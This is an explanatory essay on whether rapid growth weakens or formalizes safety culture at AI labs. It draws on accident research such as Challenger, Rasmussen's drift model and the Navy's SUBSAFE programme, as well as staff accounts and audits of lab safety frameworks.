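# Does growth dilute safety culture at AI labs or professionalize it?

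## What is at issue when an AI lab grows?

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They began as small groups that worried about what the technology might do, and they now employ thousands of people and sell products to a mass market. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) writes that Anthropic grew out of the fear that AI could end humanity and, as a $1 trillion public company, is losing allies who helped to make it. Observers disagree about how this kind of growth affects how carefully the labs handle risk.

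The dispute is about safety culture, the shared beliefs and habits that determine how people in an organisation treat risk when nobody is checking. An expert group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in 1986, in a report on the Chernobyl accident. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the same group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes that give safety issues, "as an overriding priority", the attention they deserve. The group stressed that safety culture is a matter of structure as well as attitude. Managers supply a framework of policies, duties and reviews, and staff have to respond to it with a questioning mind.

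Informal norms are unwritten expectations about safe conduct that people pass on by example. A researcher follows such a norm when she delays a launch because a test result looks odd, knowing that her colleagues would think less of her if she ignored it. Formal process means written rules, assigned roles, required reviews and records that apply no matter who holds the job. Dilution is the weakening of safety norms as an organisation grows and its staff, incentives and lines of communication change. Professionalization is the replacement of informal norms with trained specialists, defined authority and formal process. Both terms can describe the same period at a company.

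### Westrum's three types and the maturity ladder

The sociologist Ron Westrum classified organisations by how they handle information, especially bad news. He thought leaders' preoccupations shaped this. Leaders focused on personal power produce a pathological organisation, those focused on rules and departmental territory produce a bureaucratic one, and those focused on the mission produce a generative one.

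| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about problems | People hide it | People may ignore it | People go looking for it |
| Whoever brings bad news | Suffers for it | Meets with tolerance | Gets training in how to do it |
| Responsibility | Everyone dodges it | Each department minds its own | Staff share it |
| A failure leads to | A cover-up | Fair treatment of those involved | An inquiry into causes |

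Bureaucratic organisations, in the middle column, do pass warnings on through standard channels, so they are not negligent. But a warning may stop at the edge of a department because staff there see anything beyond it as somebody else's concern.

Patrick Hudson, a safety researcher at Leiden University who worked with oil and gas companies, expanded the three types into five successive stages in *Safety Culture*, a workshop paper of December 1999. After the pathological stage he added a "reactive" one, in which the organisation acts on safety only once something has gone wrong. Next comes Westrum's bureaucratic stage, which Hudson called "calculative" because managers now measure safety and calculate its cost. They produce risk assessments, statistics and many graphs. In the "proactive" stage, managers look for trouble before an accident happens. In the last stage, the generative one, safety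 is part of all the work and people stay uneasy even when nothing has gone wrong for years. According to *The "Transparency for Safety" Triangle*, trust and information sharing increase with each stage of the model.

Bureaucracy is in the middle of the ladder, so two informed people can look at the same new compliance department and draw opposite conclusions. Hudson thought an organisation could not skip this calculative stage. The later stages include its procedures, and deliberate procedures can make a company take safety seriously before its people fully believe in it. But he also found this stage "a powerful and comfortable one". Organisations settle there, and those that have moved past it slide back. Regulators can also keep them there, because the law tends to require the specialised safety staff and extensive management systems that a more advanced organisation would want to trim.

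A young AI lab does not fit this scheme well. It looks generative in that news travels fast among thirty people who share a mission, but it has few of the procedures that Hudson considered a precondition of the upper stages. When such a lab grows and becomes bureaucratic, someone who remembers the openness sees decline, while someone who noticed the missing procedures sees the first real progress. Hudson's remarks on size give some support to both views. He judged that advanced cultures are probably easier to reach in small organisations, and that large ones become heavily bureaucratic unless they take active steps against it.

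The ladder describes organisations, but there is little evidence that it predicts accidents. Hudson's paper includes a curve showing accidents falling as culture matures, but no accident counts to support it. Many case studies fit Westrum's types, but there are few systematic tests of them.

### Dilution, professionalization and box-ticking

Hudson also provides the best argument that growth dilutes safety culture, though he was not writing about AI. He held that when what people know conflicts with what they believe, belief usually wins, so an organisation can behave impeccably in easy times and badly in hard ones. A lab can easily teach new employees its safety rules, but it is harder to pass on the conviction that led its first few dozen employees to join. If it hires for other reasons, each round of hiring lowers the share of staff who hold that conviction. Growth also brings customers,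 deadlines and shareholders, which create production pressure, the pull of schedule, cost and competition against time spent on safety. The people who find problems no longer work beside those who decide on releases. On this view, written procedures replace a safety culture that the lab has already lost.

Defenders of professionalization reply that the early norms were never as strong as people remember. A norm that depends on particular people is lost when they leave, and a founder can weaken it at will without leaving a record. The nuclear advisory group asked large organizations for things that few start-ups could afford: independent internal units that oversee safety and report to senior management, documented duties without gaps or overlaps, and enough experienced staff that nobody has to rush. A company with thousands of employees can pay for all of this. It can also keep paying after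 the people who first cared have left, which is perhaps the strongest argument for professionalization.

Critics of formal process accept that big labs will have more of it, but deny that this settles the question. They say staff can carry out a safety procedure just to show that they did it, with little effect on the risk. The nuclear group itself warned that good practices fall short if people apply them mechanically. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a lab could complete every safety process it has and still drift toward failure, because the drift happens through those same processes. The title borrows a phrase from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen and documented erosion in the seals of the booster rockets, but each safe return made the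 next flight easier to approve. Without anyone having to break a rule, the burden of proof shifted until those who urged delay had to show that a launch was unsafe, rather than others having to show that it was safe.

That is a strong claim to rest on three disasters, *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, which the authors chose because investigators had documented them thoroughly. As the authors say, the cases show how drift operates, not how often it ends in failure. The cases establish that process is not sufficient, but they don't show whether a lab with a review board (a standing group that must examine and may block a release) is safer than the same lab without one.

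The three positions may be about different norms, which would make them more compatible than their advocates tend to suggest. A rule that no model is released before a set of tests for dangerous capabilities works better when written down, because it then binds people who never met the founders. Willingness to tell a chief executive that a result looks wrong is much harder to write down, and a reporting form may even weaken it if staff come to think that filing the form is all they have to do. A growing lab could therefore strengthen its testing rule while its staff become less willing to speak up. Tests would then run on schedule, but nobody would act on a worrying result, which is what the critics mean by box-ticking.

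The positions can also hold at different stages. A company might professionalize for some years and then stall. Hudson thought success was a likely cause, because once the numbers improve, managers conclude that they have solved the problem and turn to other things.

### Why nobody can install a safety culture

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, July 2026), an article on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, warns against assuming that a lab needs only to add whatever part is missing. (AUC is a common score for how well a model performs.) Drawing on the sociologist Susan Silbey, it objects to engineers' habit of treating culture as an operating system that one installs. In its account, culture affects which safety actions seem possible and legitimate to the people on the spot, but does not carry those actions out. Culture may permit a junior pilot to overrule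 a captain, but whether that decision stands depends on whether the organisation decided beforehand to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

Experiments with appointed devil's advocates have found limited effects when the dissent is not authentic or the rest of the team treats it as a procedural exercise. An official critic who lacks independence, information, protection or influence can give the appearance of scrutiny without changing anything.

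This argument most obviously challenges the view that growth professionalizes safety, since a head of safety and a review board do not amount to a culture. But it also applies to the view that growth dilutes safety culture. The word "dilution" suggests that the early lab had a safety culture that later hiring weakened, but the founders demonstrably had only a belief about a technology. A group can fear AI a great deal without having habits such as reporting near misses or letting a junior person stop the work. Kroll and colleagues, who are openly hostile to the existential-risk tradition, say that it ignores the lessons of safety science. One can discount their hostility and still accept the distinction between fearing a technology and having safe habits. Barkett and colleagues, who are far more sympathetic to worries about powerful AI, also hold that awareness of a risk does not prevent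 drift while the structures that cause the drift stay in place.

Kroll and colleagues give an example of a formal process that works in the technology industry. Site reliability engineers, who keep large internet services running, set failure thresholds in advance, and when a service crosses them, new feature launches can be delayed. Senior managers can often override this, but the override is deliberately burdensome and requires a written post-mortem. Kroll and colleagues credit the result to leaders who committed themselves before they came under pressure. They add that reliability serves the long-term business, which makes the commitment easier to keep than one that costs money without earning any back.

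### What would tell the positions apart

Observers can look at whether a lab ever uses its stopping rules. Kroll and colleagues list safety review without veto power among the warning signs in AI companies. If staff delay or cancel a release because a written rule required it, the process has some force, and the charge of box-ticking is much weaker. A rule that has never stopped anything is harder to interpret, because there may have been no model that came close to triggering it.

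Another issue is whether concerns reach someone with the authority to stop or change the work, a process safety specialists call escalation. If growth dilutes safety culture, warnings should get lost as the layers multiply, whereas professionalization should create defined channels that carry them further than informal conversation did. Even when a channel works, the warning may achieve nothing. Kroll and colleagues recount how the risk department at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test that showed the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, then responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

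It also matters what a lab does with a promise when keeping it would mean losing money or falling behind a rival, because promises that are easy to keep reveal little. Labs do revise their safety policies, and a revision may be a retreat or a sensible correction. Barkett and colleagues propose a partial way to tell which. If the lab is learning, its revisions should follow new information about safety, and if it is drifting, they should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release. They concede that the record so far fits both readings.

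Incident rates should be the deciding measure, but they are the hardest of the four to interpret. The nuclear group held that a plant's safety record reflects its culture in the long run, and suggested counting significant events and grading their severity. But the number of reported incidents rises when staff become more willing to report, so an honest lab can look worse than a secretive one. And, as Kroll and colleagues point out, an absence of observed problems does not show that there are none.

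In medicine and manufacturing, many sites do similar work, so researchers can apply these tests with some rigour by comparing sites that adopted a procedure with sites that did not. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), which is too few for a statistical comparison. Boeing and Microsoft have long histories to study, but they are only loosely analogous to AI labs. An engineer can inspect a worn seal, but it is often unclear whether an odd result from an AI system is an anomaly at all.

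Much of the evidence about the labs themselves is testimony. Several safety researchers have left and spoken publicly under their own names, but people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff. Others speak anonymously. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe it would be safe to release their strongest internal models. If that is right, worry about risk has persisted through a great deal of hiring, which is evidence against the crudest version of the dilution argument. But a reader cannot know whether the sources work on safety or in sales, or whether their worry has changed any decision.

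Companies' own documents have the opposite fault. Readers know who wrote them, but the writer has an interest in the matter. The nuclear group expected every organisation to read its description of a good safety culture and reply that it already did all this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded what twelve AI companies published about how they manage severe risks. On risk culture, eight scored 10% or lower. The chip maker NVIDIA's framework scored highest, at 75%, partly for promising regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of risk. xAI scored 50% on risk culture with a framework stating that the company "seriously considers safety and security". These grades measure what a company wrote, so a company with good habits and a terse document will score badly.

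Outside assessors could in principle look beyond the documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of them work from public information and publicly accessible products, which rarely show whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Companies that grant deeper access can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessors' findings. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see governance records and interview staff, which would let them trace a concern from the person who raised it to whoever decided what to do about it.

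## Why might growth weaken safety norms?

In a company that grows fast, newcomers soon outnumber the people who could show them how things are done. If headcount doubles each year while a tenth of the staff leave, a company of 100 people will have 200 a year later, and only 90 of them (45%) will have been there at the start. The original staff's share then falls to 20% after two years and 9% after three. The table shows the same calculation for other growth rates, with the same rate of departures.

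| Headcount each year | Original staff after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| Grows by half | 60% | 36% | 22% |
| Doubles | 45% | 20% | 9% |
| Triples | 30% | 9% | 3% |

OpenAI has grown at about this pace. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside OpenAI*, a manager who joined in October 2020 recalls about 150 staff, nearly all researchers. By mid-2025 there were more than 3,000, so the number of staff had doubled roughly every thirteen months. Even if all of the original 150 had stayed, they would have made up only 5% of the company.

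Calvin French-Owen, a start-up founder who worked there as an engineer, described the later part of this period in *Reflections on OpenAI* (July 2025). The company had a little over 1,000 people when he joined in May 2024 and over 3,000 a year later, by which time he was in the top 30% by tenure. The bottom row of the table gives the same figure, but his numbers are too round for the match to mean much. He writes that "everything breaks" when a company grows that quickly, including internal communication, reporting lines and hiring.

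These calculations assume that everyone is equally likely to leave. A norm weakens faster if the people who care most about it leave first. A former employee told Fortune (2024) that the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

On the other hand, newcomers can learn. Suppose everyone at a company starts out holding some norm, a tenth of the staff leave each year, and recruits adopt the norm at 80% of the rate among the staff they join. After three years, 94% of people would still hold the norm if the company stayed the same size, compared with about 70% if it doubled every year. If recruits learned the norm perfectly, it wouldn't weaken in either case. So whether growth weakens a norm depends on how well a lab teaches its recruits, and fast growth probably makes the teaching worse. After one year of doubling, a lab that started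 with 100 people would have 110 recruits and 90 veterans, and some recruits would learn the job from each other.

### Why later staff join

Later recruits may come for the salary, the shares or the prestige, and may not share the early staff's fear of AI. French-Owen's account of OpenAI gives some support to this. He likens the early company to Los Alamos, describing a group of scientists and tinkerers who happened to produce a hugely popular consumer app and then began selling to governments and businesses. In his experience, people who had been there longer were more likely to see OpenAI as a research lab or a non-profit meant to do good. Many engineers had come from Meta, and people on the product side measured everything in subscriptions.

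French-Owen also found that safety was "more of a thing than you might guess" from reading the company's critics. Many people were building safety systems, mostly against hate speech, self-harm, help with bioweapons and other practical risks. Fewer worked on the possibility that AI might seek power or rapidly improve itself. This could be a sign of dilution, since the founders' worry had become a minor part of the company's work. But a lab with hundreds of millions of users needs people working on self-harm. He spent thirteen months there, the last few on a product launch, so he could not compare the company with what it was in 2020.

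Employees' motives may also matter less than proponents of the dilution argument assume. Airline pilots work for pay, and passengers do not worry much about whether their pilots have a sense of mission. Motives probably matter most when employees would lose something by urging caution, for example when delaying a release would lower the value of their shares.

### What Vaughan found in the *Challenger* records

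A growing company also divides its work among specialised teams, so a warning has to pass through more people. Vaughan's study of *Challenger* shows how a warning can weaken along the way. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven, because the O-rings sealing its boosters failed.

Vaughan (2004) writes in *Theorizing disaster* that she first looked for misconduct behind the Challenger accident. The presidential commission had described managers who broke rules to keep to a schedule. She went through more than 122,000 pages of NASA's records and found that the supposed violations followed NASA's rules. For instance, managers placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters after serious O-ring damage in 1985, and the project manager then waived it before every remaining flight. Commission members took "waive" to mean "ignore", but at NASA a waiver was a signed document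 recording that engineers had done an extra review and judged an exception acceptable.

She also traced in the records how deviance became normal. When engineers found unexpected damage after a flight, they first treated it as a possible danger. They then analysed it, concluded that the risk was acceptable and set a numerical limit for it. After a successful flight, that limit became a precedent, and they repeated the process when they found worse damage. The evidence was never clear. Several clean flights might follow a damaged one, which suggested that a fix had worked, or the damage might have a cause that seemed unlikely to recur. Once damage became frequent, people took it as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted.

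Vaughan had a separate explanation for why the people responsible for oversight did not step in, which she called structural secrecy. The way an organisation divides its work can hide how serious a problem is, even if nobody conceals anything. Everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring damage, but the evidence went through four levels of review before each launch. At the lowest level, engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the review had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and the ambiguities and contradictory data had been left out. Senior officials depended on the project teams for their information, so they approved what the teams had already accepted.

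Vaughan's account fits the years before the accident better than the night before the launch. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and it was 36°F at liftoff. This decision looks more like a suppressed objection than a gradual loss of judgment. Vaughan replies that the same engineers had produced the earlier charts accepting the risk, so they had little to justify a sudden change of mind. Rank also played a part. One engineer told investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but "I'm not of that grade structure or anything". A lab of thirty people has few grades, so rank is less likely to stop someone there from objecting.

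### Rasmussen's model of drift

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen tried to explain why organisations move toward accidents without anyone choosing to. He pictured the possible ways of doing a job as a space bounded by bankruptcy, the heaviest workload people will accept, and the limit of safe operation. Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, while staff look for ways to save effort. Together, these pressures tend to move the work toward the safety boundary. People are always trying small variations in how they do things, and the variations that save time or money tend to stick.

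Backup safeguards make this drift hard to notice. When a system has several layers of protection, a team that skips one sees no harm as long as the other layers work, and may reasonably conclude that the step was unnecessary. How close the team is to an accident depends on whether other teams have neglected their own safeguards, which it usually cannot see.

Rasmussen's main example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had each made the ship less stable. Separately, operations managers had put the crew under time pressure and moved the ship to a port with a different kind of berth, which changed the docking procedure. People in each part of the business were trying to keep costs down, and none of them could see how the decisions combined. In a very small company, one person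 might have known about all of these decisions.

Customers and investors strengthen the push for efficiency. Rasmussen recalled a marine safety official who feared that safety would decline because banks and investors, rather than shipping professionals, increasingly ran the ships. At OpenAI, French-Owen's team built Codex, a coding agent, in seven weeks from first lines of code to public launch. They worked most weekends because "every week counted", and he and his colleagues were watching Meta, Google and Anthropic closely. He does not claim that they cut any safety work to meet the date, but Rasmussen argues that people under this kind of pressure seldom notice when they cut it.

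In Rasmussen's model, safety culture counteracts pressures that never stop, so he thought it worked only as long as someone kept it up. He preferred to make the safety boundary visible, so that people know when they are near it. This is difficult for an AI lab because its researchers often do not know where the boundary is.

The model is persuasive but hard to test. Rasmussen drew it from court reports on disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, so it has the same limit as the cases that Barkett and colleagues chose. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation, which supports the model's logic but adds no evidence from real companies.

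### Are larger firms more dangerous?

Larger employers do not, on the whole, have worse accident records, though one would expect them to if growth generally weakened safety. *Small Businesses and Workplace Fatality Risk* (Mendeloff, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined workplace deaths in the United States. It separated the size of a site from the size of the firm, since a large restaurant chain may consist of small workplaces. Death rates were highest at the smallest sites and fell steadily as sites got larger. After accounting for site size, the study found that firm size made little difference.

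One exception was at sites with fewer than 20 workers, where death rates were two to five times higher if the owner was a middle-sized business, with 20 to 999 employees, than if it was a smaller or larger one (Insurance Journal, 2006). Christopher Nelson, one of the researchers, explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Safety Seen in Small Numbers* that when a small business expands and adds locations, the complexities of management can overshadow safety. The article suggests that firms with 1,000 or more employees do better because they can afford consultants or a safety department.

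The study compared firms of different sizes and did not follow firms as they grew. It is therefore only a plausible guess that a company becomes more dangerous as it outgrows its founder's supervision and then safer once it can pay for specialists. That pattern would partly support both sides of the dispute over AI labs.

Injury figures are less clear than those for deaths. Small workplaces in the United States have reported lower injury rates than larger ones, and *Establishment size and risk of occupational injury* found that neither the make-up of the workforce nor staff turnover accounted for the gap. Under-reporting may be part of the reason, since a sprained wrist is easier to leave out of the records than a death. In construction, statistics from Canada, Italy and South Korea suggest that larger firms are safer, but European and Danish figures do not confirm it (Pedersen, Hannerz and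 colleagues, 2011, *Enterprise size and risk of hospital treated injuries among manual construction workers*). Pedersen and colleagues also point out that larger firms may look safer because they employ a higher proportion of office workers, who are less exposed to danger. An AI lab that hired a thousand salespeople would lower its incidents per employee in the same way, without making its models safer.

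All these studies count accidents that mostly harm one worker at a time, such as electrocutions. The accidents that Vaughan and Rasmussen studied arose from many people's decisions, and largely harmed passengers and crew who had no part in those decisions. A serious failure at an AI lab would be more like the accidents they studied. A company can have an excellent record on ordinary injuries and still be heading for a disaster, so the RAND findings are weak evidence about labs in either direction.

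### Size, speed and pressure

AI labs usually grow, hire quickly and come under commercial pressure at the same time, so it is difficult to tell which of these weakens safety norms. NASA's history helps separate them. NASA did not seek profit, but it had to compete for congressional funding, and its leaders accelerated the launch schedule to secure it. Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that NASA cut its safety workforce even as the number of flights rose. Rapid hiring therefore cannot explain the drift toward the *Challenger* accident.

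Changing its people did not solve NASA's problem either. After the *Challenger* accident, the managers responsible for the flawed decisions moved to other posts or retired early, and the agency revised many of its procedures. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after a piece of foam struck the wing. Engineers had seen foam strikes on earlier flights and had come to accept them, much as their predecessors had accepted the O-ring damage. Budget and schedule pressure had continued, and the programmes still funded the safety offices that were supposed to check them.

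A lab's safety may not depend mainly on keeping its original staff, because people with long experience can also drift from safety norms, and new people in the same position may repeat what their predecessors did. None of the accident studies measured how quickly firms grew, so claims about the effect of fast hiring itself rest largely on inference.

Growth seems dangerous when the work grows faster than the capacity to check it. A manager on the booster project told Vaughan that the rising launch rate had left his team "getting buried under all this stuff", working overtime to complete the procedures each flight required. For a lab, the comparable figure would be the number of releases per qualified reviewer, which can rise even while the safety team is growing.

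## Why might formal process protect safety better?

A lab can hire more reviewers so that each one handles fewer releases. Safety specialists add time for review and knowledge that product teams often lack, such as how to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. But hiring alone gives them no power. If a reviewer reports to the manager whose launch she is reviewing, even an excellent analysis may change nothing.

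Written procedures stay in place after the people who wrote them leave, and they make lapses easier to see. If a rule requires a signed test report before each release, anyone can later notice that one is missing. The company can also use past reports to compare what it expected from a model with what happened.

A review board can also have the power to block a release. Before the *Challenger* launch, the burden of proof had shifted onto the engineers who wanted to wait. A company can decide in advance to put that burden on those who want to release, by requiring named people to sign off first. This also helps junior staff to object. The engineer who told investigators that he was not of the right grade to stop the launch might have found it easier to object if his job had included that authority.

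Between releases, a compliance team tracks what the law and company policy require and checks that promised fixes happen. It can also give someone a way to raise a concern without going through their own manager. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists protection from retaliation among the signs of a healthy risk culture.

Procedures may eventually change what people believe, too. The psychologist James Reason (1997) argued that organisational cultures grow mainly out of shared practices, so a company can engineer a safety culture by putting the right practices together. Kroll and colleagues object to the idea of installing a culture and would dislike the word "engineer". But Reason's claim is more modest than the word suggests, because he expected the culture to emerge gradually, through persistence.

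### The three lines of defence

Many large companies arrange these functions in three "lines of defence". In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI describes how an AI developer could do the same.

| Line | Who at an AI lab | Task | A known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Research leads and product managers | Build the models and manage their risks | Their incentives favour profit over caution |
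| Second | Risk, legal and compliance staff | Support the first line and challenge it | They may lack independence or technical skill |
| Third | Internal audit | Check the other two and report to the board of directors | Senior managers may capture it |

The third line, internal audit, exists because most directors work part-time and learn about the company from the executives they oversee. NASA's senior officials had a similar problem when they relied on project teams for information. Internal auditors work independently of management and tell the board how far it can trust the reports it receives.

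In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett considered promises to pause development if safeguards prove inadequate. A pause would be very expensive, so those involved have a strong incentive to decide that the safeguards are adequate, and they might comply only superficially. Auditors could detect this by attending meetings, interviewing staff, reading documents and taking reports from whistleblowers.

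Schuett looked at public information about the leading developers and found no sign of an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found that developers did commission outside tests of their models and obtain security certificates, but found little evidence that anyone checked their governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. They also cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a lab with a yearly audit could release three models between audits.

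An audit can also examine the wrong thing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Microsoft half marks on this point because the company's framework mentions independent internal audit but leaves unclear whether the auditors check that its controls work or only that staff followed the steps.

The evidence for the three lines model is thin. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, three-quarters of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study showing that it reduces risk. The closest evidence, a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, concerns only internal audit. Managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, though their perceptions may not reflect actual changes in risk. Critics add that extra lines can create a false sense of security,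 since each group may assume that another has dealt with the problem. Schuett still thinks a lab should adopt the model, and that most of the benefit depends on how it does so.

### Enabling and coercive rules

Staff may welcome a procedure in one company and evade a similar one in another. Adler and Borys (1996), in *Two Types of Bureaucracy*, tried to explain why. Earlier research had produced contradictory results. For example, formal rules were associated with lower job satisfaction among social service workers but higher satisfaction among forest rangers. Adler and Borys argued that researchers had measured how many rules people had but neglected what kind. They distinguished enabling rules, which help people master their work, from coercive rules, which managers use to extract effort and obedience from people they distrust.

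Adler and Borys borrowed the distinction from machine design. In the 1970s, Xerox's photocopiers became so complicated that users walked away from paper jams. The company had hoped to build a copier that required no intelligence from its users, but mistakes and jams continued. It then redesigned the copiers so that users could see how they worked and clear the jams themselves. Adler and Borys thought that procedures, too, could be designed either to require no intelligence from the people using them or to help those people understand the work and fix problems themselves.

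One difference is whether people can fix a procedure when it doesn't work. At NUMMI, a car plant in California that used Toyota's methods, workers timed their own jobs and wrote the standard method with their supervisors. If someone departed from it, either that person needed training or the method needed revision, whereas under a coercive procedure the departure is simply an offence.

An enabling procedure is also transparent about its purpose and shows people where their task fits into the larger process. At one company certified to ISO 9000, an international quality standard, engineers wrote the procedures and employees had to sign them like contracts, without learning the reasons behind them. The employees saw this as "a way for the higher-ups to cover their asses" and secretly worked around the rules.

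The last difference is flexibility. Another company discovered that its engineers were secretly skipping steps when they made small design changes. Closer study showed that some of those steps were unnecessary in certain cases. The company wrote a new procedure with four routes and guidance on choosing between them, so engineers could openly skip steps when it was safe. A lab could similarly require less testing for a minor update than for a new model, provided that the product team did not decide alone which category a release belonged to.

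This theory is about employees' attitudes and does not predict accident rates. Employees may like a useless rule or resent one that could prevent a disaster. Flexibility is also risky where nobody knows the safe limits. NASA's waivers were flexible, explained and documented, yet they helped engineers accept worse and worse damage.

Adler and Borys also held that enabling rules depend on employees sharing the organisation's goals to some extent. Formal process therefore cannot fully replace the conviction of early employees as a lab grows. If later recruits care mainly about shipping products, they may see even a well-designed safety procedure as an obstacle, and managers may have to enforce it.

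### The loss of *Thresher* and the SUBSAFE programme

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is probably the best case for formal process. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. The officer responsible for SUBSAFE's technical requirements told Congress that nobody knows the exact cause (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). The Navy believes that a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, and that salt water then shorted electrical equipment and the reactor shut down. When the crew tried to surface, ice blocked the pipes carrying the air needed to empty the ballast tanks.

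*Thresher* had about 3,000 joints of this kind. During its last maintenance period, the shipyard tested 145 of them, on the condition that testing would not delay the vessel, and 14% fell below standard. If the rest were no better, more than 400 joints in total were defective, but the submarine still went to sea.

The Navy created SUBSAFE within two months and issued its requirements that December. The programme aims only to keep water out of the submarine and to make sure that it can surface if water gets in. Other programmes cover fire, weapons and the reactor. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that this narrow scope makes the extra rigour easier to accept.

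Before a submarine can operate without restrictions, the Navy must certify its design, materials, construction and testing. Certification depends on "objective quality evidence", which means facts from observations, measurements or tests that someone else can verify. Workers sign for what they have done, and the Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine. Work without a record does not count toward certification, even if the worker did it well.

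SUBSAFE also separates the people who feel production pressure from those who decide what is safe. A programme manager controls cost and schedule, but may choose only designs that an independent technical authority has approved. A separate safety office checks that both comply. At the final review, any of the three can stop certification until the others have resolved the problem. The technical authority can grant exceptions, but it treats them as unusual and must accept responsibility for the risk.

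Audit teams have 20 to 30 members, about four-fifths of them from other SUBSAFE sites, so the auditors take what they learn back to their own workplaces. They also audit headquarters. Each year staff watch a video about *Thresher* and listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, with a reminder that people were dying as it happened. The training gives newcomers some of the feeling that veterans acquired from the accident. The programme has about 40,000 people, many of them private contractors, so the Navy could hardly rely on veterans to pass that feeling on in person.

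### What the submarine record can prove

Sullivan told Congress that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years, and had lost only one since. That submarine, the USS *Scorpion*, had no SUBSAFE certificate. Retired Rear Admiral Clarke Orzalli, who chaired the SUBSAFE oversight committee, writes that no certified submarine sank in the programme's first 50 years.

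The average of one loss every three years exaggerates the contrast. *SUBSAFE* (2006), a presentation by the NASA safety official Jim Lloyd, lists the losses by year, and most of them came early in the period.

| Period | Submarines lost outside combat | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1915 to 1944 | 13 | 2.3 years |
| 1945 to April 1963 | 3, including *Thresher* | About 6 years |
| April 1963 to June 2006 | 1 (*Scorpion*) | One loss in 43 years |

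Losses had therefore become much rarer before SUBSAFE existed. The later fall could be partly due to chance. If the yearly risk had stayed the same after 1945, the probability that at most one of the four losses by June 2006 would come after *Thresher* is roughly 8%. But the Navy started SUBSAFE because of a loss, so the earlier period was bound to end with one. Excluding *Thresher* raises the probability to about 21%. The improvement is probably real, but there were too few losses to establish it.

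The record also cannot show which part of the programme helped. Over these decades, the fleet moved from diesel to nuclear power, and the number of boats and how the Navy used them changed. The response to *Thresher* also included better machinery, such as a redesigned ballast system and valves the crew could close from a central panel. These improvements might explain as much of the record as the audits and separate authorities do.

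The Navy postponed SUBSAFE inspections of the submarine *Scorpion* to shorten an overhaul, and the vessel sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Sullivan testified that the programme would not have prevented the loss, and Leveson reports that the most likely cause was one of the submarine's own torpedoes exploding. The case is therefore better evidence that senior officers can set aside a safety rule under pressure than that following the rule would have saved the crew.

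Safety can also decline while the record stays clean. In 1969, tests on the USS *Queenfish* gave surprisingly poor results, and the Navy added periodic inspections. In the mid-1980s, after the Navy ordered a review of the whole programme and gave its safety office more independence, reviewers found complacency and people who had begun to treat requirements as goals. No certified submarine sank in either period, so neither problem showed up in the count of losses. The later review is stronger evidence for formal process than that count, because it shows the Navy correcting a failure before anyone died from it.

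In January 2005 the USS *San Francisco* ran into an underwater mountain. One sailor died, but the pressure hull held, the ballast system worked and the submarine returned to port under its own power. SUBSAFE protects these functions, and the ballast system was one of those that had failed on *Thresher*.

An AI lab could copy SUBSAFE's signatures, vetoes and separation of powers. Certification would be harder to copy, because SUBSAFE does not accept probabilistic estimates of risk, which people usually cannot verify. A lab that applied the same standard might have little left to base a decision on.

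### High-reliability organisations

Leveson chose SUBSAFE because it had succeeded, which weakens it as evidence. A larger body of research has a similar problem. Starting in the 1980s, Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and others studied what they called high-reliability organisations, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They were partly answering the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and that leave little time to recover.

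The researchers described organisations that followed strict procedures but also deferred to the expertise of front-line staff. On an aircraft carrier, crews constantly drill standard routines, but a junior member of the deck crew who sees a danger can halt a landing. When the pace rises, whoever knows most about a problem makes the decisions, whatever their rank. If labs could do the same, they could have both written rules and the openness of a small team.

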